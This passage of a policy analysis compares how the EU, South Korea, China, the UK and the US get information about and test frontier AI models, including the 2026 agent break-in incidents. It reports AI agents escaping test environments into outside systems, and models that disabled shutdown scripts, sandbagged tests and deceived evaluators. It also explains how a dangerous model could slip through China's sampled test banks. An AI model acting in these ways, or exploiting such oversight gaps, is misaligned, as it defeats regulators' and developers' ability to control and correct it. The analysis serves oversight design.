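Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them after August 2026, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

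The AI Office used those powers three weeks after getting them. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies before the office, had found the office's approach very cooperative before August.

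Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent no such request to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so by number of recipients, the first wave of requests was at least as much about training data as about catastrophic risk.

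The first hard case was the summer's security incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

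By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. This is the clearest example so far of what the European approach adds, since California's officials would probably need a subpoena to get more than the companies volunteered.

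By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92 and no fine, so everything known about how the EU's access powers work comes from reading the rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

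### Whether the Act reaches the laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal answer to the Commission, because the agents escaped during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say that the Act therefore does not apply to testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over the period from March to May in the example, when the company is already using the model internally.

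The Commission has several replies. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably meets that description if an agent breaks into another company's network, even if the developer did not intend it. The exemption would not apply at all if the model being tested was already on sale. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run.

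These seem good arguments, but the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final authority to interpret it, and a developer facing a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would have a strong reason to seek a ruling. Until the court rules, the Commission's access to information about unreleased models depends partly on companies choosing not to contest its interpretation.

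### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems above a compute threshold. A government decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and combined it with other criteria. Companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

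Korean law therefore requires companies to give the ministry an account of their risk management, while the EU's Act leaves routine filing to a voluntary code. In most other respects the Korean law requires less. It does not specifically require raw test results or samples. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand materials and send officials to inspect a company's documents, but it has no express power like the EU's to run its own tests on a model.

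The maximum fine is just 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a fiftieth of California's maximum. If a company fails to submit its results, the ministry must first order it to correct the failure, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order.

The ministry is not collecting fines for now. It announced a grace period of at least one year and said it would open investigations during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious harm to the public. The duty to submit safety results has been law since January 2026, but outside such cases a company faces no penalty for ignoring it before January 2027, so until then it works much like a voluntary arrangement.

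It may also have applied to few companies. Korean news reports at the start said that no model yet met all the criteria. The Act does not require the ministry to publish what it receives, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether any developer has since filed.

### Much paper, little knowledge?

Christoph warned before enforcement began that the EU could end up with paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no safety information anyone can act on. The small number of officials available to read it gives this worry some support. The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended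 having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can hire outside experts, but few are available and developers have often hired them already. The Scientific Panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for several developers. The July regulation requires the Commission to take account of an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it will further reduce the number of experts the office can hire.

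The August questions are harder to interpret. After a year of dialogues and filings, the Commission still had to ask some developers how they secured their models and what access they gave to evaluators. Either the earlier documents had not covered these points or the office did not trust them. But Virkkunen's remark that other developers needed no request suggests that the dialogues had worked with them, and that before August much of what the office knew depended on developers' willingness to talk.

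A more basic problem is that a company can file only what it knows. Even a complete and honest Model Report written in the spring of 2026 would have omitted Anthropic's January incident, which the company found only in August. Random samples would hardly have helped. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample of five would have had about a 1 in 9,400 chance of including one. Samples are good for judging whether a test was well designed and how a model usually behaves. For rare behaviour, the Code relies on developers to pass on the cases that shaped their own view of the risk, which can include only cases they noticed.

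No public example shows the AI Office learning of a severe risk from a filed document before the developer disclosed it. This is weak evidence because filings are confidential, and the office might have found something and dealt with it privately. But in the one public case, Anthropic found the incidents itself and announced them, and the Commission's powers became relevant afterwards.

Article 92 is the strongest answer to the objection, because a regulator with an employee's access to a model can look for things the company has missed. The Commission can use it even when nothing in the company's file looks suspicious. It could pick a model whose paperwork looks excellent, cite a systemic risk it wants to investigate, and check whether its own tests agree with the Model Report. Until it has done this at least once, no one, including the office, will know how far to trust the reports it holds.

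## The case for registration before release: China

Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its provincial offices routinely test generative AI services. A company generally has to let them test a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. By contrast, the European Commission has so far announced no test of a model under the AI Act.

Defenders of this system argue that no public service should launch before officials have seen it. Officials' control over the launch also gives them leverage that officials in California and the EU lack. A Chinese company can't launch until its answers satisfy the regulator, so evasive answers delay its launch.

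The other argument is that officials learn by dealing with developers repeatedly. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on "running alongside" the industry. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, regulators make spot checks, and officials adjust the rules as the technology changes.

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, put the case more cautiously. They wrote that before China had a registry, its officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that even a skeletal record of the main algorithms could show them where to ask for more. They compared this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many observers called futile. Officials slowly came to understand the industry and tightened the rules until they had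 the control they wanted. But officials started with little understanding of algorithms. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had to explain theirs to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

### Two systems, one vocabulary

The CAC runs two systems that are easy to confuse because their rules use nearly the same words. The algorithm registry dates from 2022 and collects basic facts about an algorithm, usually once it is in use. The generative AI filing works more like an approval, and it grew out of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which China issued in July 2023.

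| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and suppliers of "deep synthesis" technology | Providers of generative AI services to the public that can do the same |
| When | Within 10 working days after the service starts | Before launch |
| With which office | The CAC, through a national online system | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
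| What officials receive | Names and sources of training datasets, any use of personal data, a security self-assessment | A security self-assessment, the user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, and accounts for trying the service |
| What the public sees | A short description of the algorithm | The service's name, its provider and a filing number |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 working days once the papers are complete | Two months on average in Beijing |

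The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists the systems these rules cover, from news feeds and search results to the dispatch of delivery riders. In January 2023 the deep synthesis rules extended registration to companies that generate text, images, voices or virtual people, and to those that supply them with the technology. Baidu therefore registered its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

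Registration is required by statute, but the penalty is small. A company that ignores an order to register can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000.

Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what officials receive. They found no sign that companies hand over their code. The public gets much less information. For example, the public entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, gives only a general formula that readers could have guessed, in which the algorithm adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

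### When filing becomes approval

The 2023 Interim Measures only repeat the earlier duties. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms under the 2022 rules. In practice, the CAC added a second procedure to the first, an arrangement Chinese lawyers call "dual registration". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reconstructs the second procedure from official documents and interviews with lawyers who had taken companies through it in 2024.

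The company usually registers its algorithm first, which is largely a formality. For a public service, it then submits the longer set of papers and creates test accounts for the provincial office. Officials or their contractors question the model. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether every province runs its own tests or some just forward the papers to Beijing. They also described rules that changed from month to month.

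Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Zhang's description fits the text of the rules, but the repeated rounds of testing for public chatbots support Sheehan's.

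Companies do not formally fail. A company whose filing is not accepted adjusts its model and tries again, possibly for a long time, and the government publishes only the filings it accepts. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had completed the filing process. That figure is not a pass rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to launch them.

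The process now seems faster. In February 2026, Beijing officials said one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city then had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China.

A company whose product calls a model that someone else has already filed can use a simpler process: it registers with the local office and must tell users which model the product relies on. Officials then don't have to test the same model hundreds of times, but they may learn little about what each product lets the model do.

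The national list had 190 models in August 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count is in a November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the agency was already struggling with the volume and considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

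### Inside the security assessment

Companies prepare for the filing by following the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But it exists to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its service accepted. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

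The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination and five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

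The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website, the company samples the source and must reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, under the same limit, and then filters everything it plans to use. Assessors check the result by hand and with software.

The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Assessors draw 1,000 or more of these questions and count the answers that contain none of the 31 risks.

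Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religion. Without the second bank, a company could pass by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
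|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable | 100 each time |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

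The standard's predecessor, a technical document known as TC260-003, set the same pass marks in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The 2025 version adds step-by-step methods for checking compliance, including how many records an assessor should pull. In the introduction to its translation of the new standard, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because the country's AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

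The procedure has some advantages over American and European reporting as a source of information. Officials know in advance which questions a company should ask its service and what score the service needs, whereas California leaves both to the developer. Officials can also test the service with their own questions.

### How a dangerous model could pass

The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. An assessor could count a recipe for a pathogen under terrorism or under other content that the law prohibits. But the standard does not require assessors to test whether a model will provide one, and its scoring would make such an answer easy to miss.

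Suppose a company did put 20 questions about making a pathogen into a bank of 2,000, and its model gave dangerous help with every one. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them, adding one percentage point to the failure rate, against a limit of 10%. If the company put the same 20 questions into a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse, a draw of 300 would include about 12, fewer than the 15 wrong answers allowed. The model could pass both tests. A pass rate is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot produces ordinary prohibited content, but it is less suited to tail risk because a single dangerous answer can matter more than all the others.

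The tests also measure what a model writes in reply to a question, but an agent's most dangerous behaviour may appear only when it has tools and network access. The standard's cybersecurity provisions mostly cover attacks on the model. Companies must look for hidden backdoors and monitor for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data, but they do not have to assess how well the model can attack others.

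TC260-003 went slightly further, advising providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for models helping with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the national standard that replaced it omits the passage.

The filing also does not give officials notice of large training runs. A service must file because of its possible influence on the public, whatever the size of its model, whereas American and European laws start from training compute. The known attachments do not include a FLOP figure. A list of 1,245 services therefore mixes China's most capable models with many modest ones, and officials must use other means to tell them apart.

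Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the system does not cover internal use. In the January-to-May example, a Beijing company planning a May launch would need to file around March if its filing took the average two months. The CAC might then get its first look at about the time the company's engineers began using the model, and neither California nor the EU guarantees officials hands-on access that early. But the officials would see the service as the company meant to sell it, with its safeguards on, and not the version the engineers were using or the March logs.

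Another gap is that the Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing model weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. If a company also runs a chatbot on the same model, the CAC will have tested that chatbot, but the result may not hold for a copy that somebody has retrained to stop refusing requests. A company that publishes only the weights and offers no service in China arguably has nothing to file.

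The CAC stays in touch with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own assessments after important updates, but they need not wait for officials to test the new version. The November notice recorded only one change to an existing filing in two months. The CAC may hear about updates in other ways, but the public list records few of them.

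Some products probably avoid the process entirely. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists. Many of the products may have broken rules unrelated to filing, but officials are unlikely to have seen them all before launch.

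### Severe risks without legal duties

Chinese officials and their advisers do worry about catastrophic AI risks, but they write about them in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version in 2024 and a second in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. In that version, TC260 also warned that AI could help extremists learn to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its safety guidelines applied to every stage of a system's life, so they covered development as well as public services (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

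TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. It calls on its readers to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress could exceed human foresight and control.

The risks listed are close to those American and European evaluators test for. Models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. Agents may launch cyberattacks nobody asked for while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework notes that users can strip the safeguards from open-source models, and that developers cannot then repair every copy. It also says outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards of closed models, because only the developer designs them.

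One passage describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment into other organisations' real systems. TC260 cites industry reports for these cases, and the last closely resembles the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. In this passage, China's standards committee was learning about severe risks from the same public disclosures as everyone else, though a filing for a Chinese chatbot could hardly have revealed what happened inside an American laboratory.

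The framework creates no legal duties. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance. It contains no penalty for companies that ignore it, and developers need not send the government an assessment of any of these risks. That September, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CNR that China still urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of the strength of models' guardrails. His remark suggests that even the CAC does not regard the filing tests as enough.

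China's binding rules of 2026 mostly concern other dangers. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January, and Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) for that month called it a foundation for AI governance. The law commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI, but it does not require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Separate regulations cover cybersecurity incident reporting.

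In April the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions, which took effect in July. Providers must build security into each stage of the service and may not pass users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). A general AI law could go further, but China had none by the summer of 2026. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported only that the government intended to speed up work on AI legislation.

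A compulsory test before launch can cover more than political content, and the CAC may not need a new law to ask about severe risks. Like the framework, TC260-003 was only a technical document from a standards committee, and companies followed it because they wanted their filings accepted. The CAC could give the framework similar force by refusing to accept the filing for a public service until the company had tested the model for biological and cyber capabilities.

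Such a change would still leave out models in internal use, and an ordinary test account would not be enough. Officials would need a version of the model without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and a controlled environment for watching it act as an agent. Version 3.0 recommends regulatory sandboxes, but mainly as a way to give new products room for trial and error.

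## The case for access by agreement: the United Kingdom and the US federal government

British and American officials also test AI models before release, but they do so by agreement with developers, since no British or US federal law gives them the right to. Supporters of this approach argue that a company that wants the testers' help will show them more, and sooner, than one that fears a fine if a test goes badly. They add that a mandate could delay useful products and lock poor tests into rules. The worry about poor tests seems reasonable, since China's filing tests do not cover a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

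The voluntary approach has also produced results. CAISI, the US federal testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The European Commission had announced no evaluations by early December, though it had held its legal powers for only four months.

### How AISI got in without a statute

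The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. A year later the institute had tested 16 models. Officials said companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has much to offer developers. It advertises £66 million in annual funding, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and backing from the prime minister's office. It has also recruited specialists who could earn more in industry. When they find flaws in a model's safeguards, the developer can fix them before criminals find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests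 with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

Most public information about the agreements comes from short official descriptions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a filter works can target its weak points instead of guessing, as a customer would have to. AISI also says that its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models and let it support the companies' safety decisions.

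As Sandle reported, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that AISI had access before release to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same. But AISI can't insist on access to any model a company withholds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anything will happen if AISI judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees.

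### Britain's missing law

The UK has not legislated since. In 2024 the government promised a law to put the institute on a statutory footing, and officials told Hersey's publication, MLex, that this would make it easier to work with more companies. MLex reported that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, later told lawmakers that testing might stay voluntary even with such a law. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of security measures. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that it includes changes to legislation and a new incident response. A month later, the Commons committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

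By December ministers were arguing that a law could threaten Britain's access to AI models. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it alone required independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. If Britain kept an untested model off its market, others could still build it, and British companies and security agencies would lack a tool that their attackers might have. The government would rather agree common safeguards with other countries during its G20 presidency in 2027.

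Reynolds's argument holds only if developers would rather leave the British market than submit to a test that most of them already take. Their behaviour in the EU gives mixed evidence. In 2024 Meta held back some models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, yet the leading developers still sell there under a law with much larger fines than Britain is likely to impose. Britain is a smaller market, so a company loses less by withholding a product there. Putting the present arrangements into law would give companies little reason to leave, but a law that let officials block releases might give them one.

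Reynolds was responding to Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service. The day before the interview, Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She also compared the more than £2 trillion she said is spent on AI worldwide each year with the £80 million a year that AISI receives.

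### CAISI's agreements

CAISI belongs to the standards agency NIST, which has no power to regulate AI developers. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do other research with the companies. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities, because the public version may refuse a request that the model could carry out. Staff from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they could not enter into a company's public product.

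Developers "frequently" give CAISI models without their safeguards, which is better evidence for the voluntary view than the number of evaluations. Californian and South Korean law do not expressly give officials such models, and neither does China's routine filing, though the EU's rules would let officials ask for as much as CAISI gets. But "frequently" also means that developers sometimes don't provide these models, and CAISI cannot order them to.

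The government can change the agreements too. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST presents this flexibility as a strength because it lets testing keep up with the technology. But a later administration could also drop a subject from the tests without a vote in Congress or public notice.

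### The order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, President Trump set up a further arrangement by executive order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

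The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

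The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so officials could see a model quite early. If the developer in the January-to-May example planned to give its model to trusted partners on 1 April, the government could have it from 2 March, about when the company's own engineers began using it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed the model over on 31 March would also comply with the order.

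The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements in that its benchmarks measure only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework, and the government would have to rely on CAISI to test it.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot reinterpret the order to make the 30 days a compulsory waiting period. Congress could still create a licensing system by statute.

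The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but an official would not describe its contents to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 3 August). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. No public version appears to have been released by early December, so outsiders cannot check what officials may do with a model or what they have agreed to do if it alarms them.

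The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that the framework will stay voluntary in practice. If most large developers take part, customers and courts may come to see participation as ordinary care, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure. The government might then get much of what a mandate would give it, but companies would be pushed to meet a standard they could not read in advance. If an agency made a binding rule instead, it would normally have to publish a draft and invite comments.

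### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and ensures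 that the company fixes the problems.

The accord gave no dates. The administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

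None of this requires a company to tell the government anything about a model. The auditor reports to the board, which does not have to pass the report on. The plans due in December should become public, but they will describe future controls, not the results of existing ones. Under Illinois's audit rule, by contrast, the state will get at least a redacted copy of each report.

Officials may still benefit indirectly. If an auditor warns a board in writing that nobody reads the logs of a model in internal use, an investigator can subpoena that warning. A company that hires an auditor for the accord may also have to say so in the documents it publishes under California's law.

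Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". It creates no legal requirements, though the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies already took some of the steps or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

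### Japan's duty without a penalty

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then offer guidance and advice. The Act contains no fines, so a company that ignores a request breaks the law but risks little beyond harm to its reputation. Japanese officials can still cite a statute when they ask for information, which British officials cannot.

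### The case for compulsory testing

Earlier promises give reason for caution about the new ones. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration internal and external testing of their models before release. At Bletchley Park that November, leading developers also agreed to government testing. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Google later told *Time* magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model in March 2025.

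Neither episode led to a penalty. If Narayan's description was right, access had improved by August 2026, so pressure and persuasion can work without a law. But they took nearly three years, and access still depended on other people's choices. It stopped for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing compulsory in the United States. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most compute-intensive models would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. A company that did not comply could not release its model commercially and would face a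 fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill partly addresses the worry that a law would lock in bad tests, because it leaves the design of the tests to the department and expires after seven years. It does less to prevent delay, because the department would need enough skilled testers to avoid holding up every release, and CAISI and AISI already compete with the developers for such people. A statute also cannot easily compel the informal help that makes a test good, such as an engineer explaining which part of a safeguard seems weakest, so a company could meet every written request and volunteer nothing else.

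However, companies can still help voluntarily when a regulator has the power to compel them. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered documents to the European Commission after the summer's security incidents, and the Commission could demand more when these were not enough, a power that AISI and CAISI lack.

Congress has not acted on the bill. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the two senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A separate group of senators was negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the day of the accord (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan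 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Another safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, then failed because a Republican objected (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

### When a developer declines

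| Arrangement | What officials can get | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| AISI agreements | Models before release, non-public tools, details of safeguards | No penalty |
| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No penalty |
| June 2026 US framework | Up to 30 days with a model whose cyber abilities cross a classified threshold | No penalty, but possible informal pressure |
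| September 2026 accord | Nothing specified; reports go to the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cooperation with government measures and investigations | Breach of a legal duty, but no fine |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law) | Code, training data, weights and training details, on request | No commercial release, and at least $1 million a day |

If the developer in the hypothetical case declined to share its model in April, British and US federal officials would have to wait until May and buy access like anyone else. They could then run many of the same tests, but the model's safeguards would be on and the public would already be using it.

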